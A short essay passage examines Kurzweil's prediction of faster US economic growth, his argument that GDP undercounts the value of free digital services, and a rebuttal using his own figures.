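Kurzweil once expected the acceleration to show up in economic statistics. In 2001 he wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5 percent a year that policymakers treated as a limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

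In his 2024 book, Kurzweil replies that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. The IBM computer he used as a student added $3.1 million to GDP when MIT bought it. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars. He also uses the time Americans spent on social media to estimate that it was worth over $1 trillion a year to them around 2019. The advertising revenue counted in GDP was about $36 billion.

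Kurzweil is right that GDP misses the value of free services, but his estimate of that value, a trillion dollars, is too small to hide an acceleration in growth. It was about 5 percent of US GDP in 2019, and if it built up over fifteen years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to growth each year. The smartphone comparison also supports Quiggin's view better than Kurzweil's. If people will pay only a few hundred dollars for hundreds of thousands of times as much computing power, most of the extra calculations are worth very little to them.
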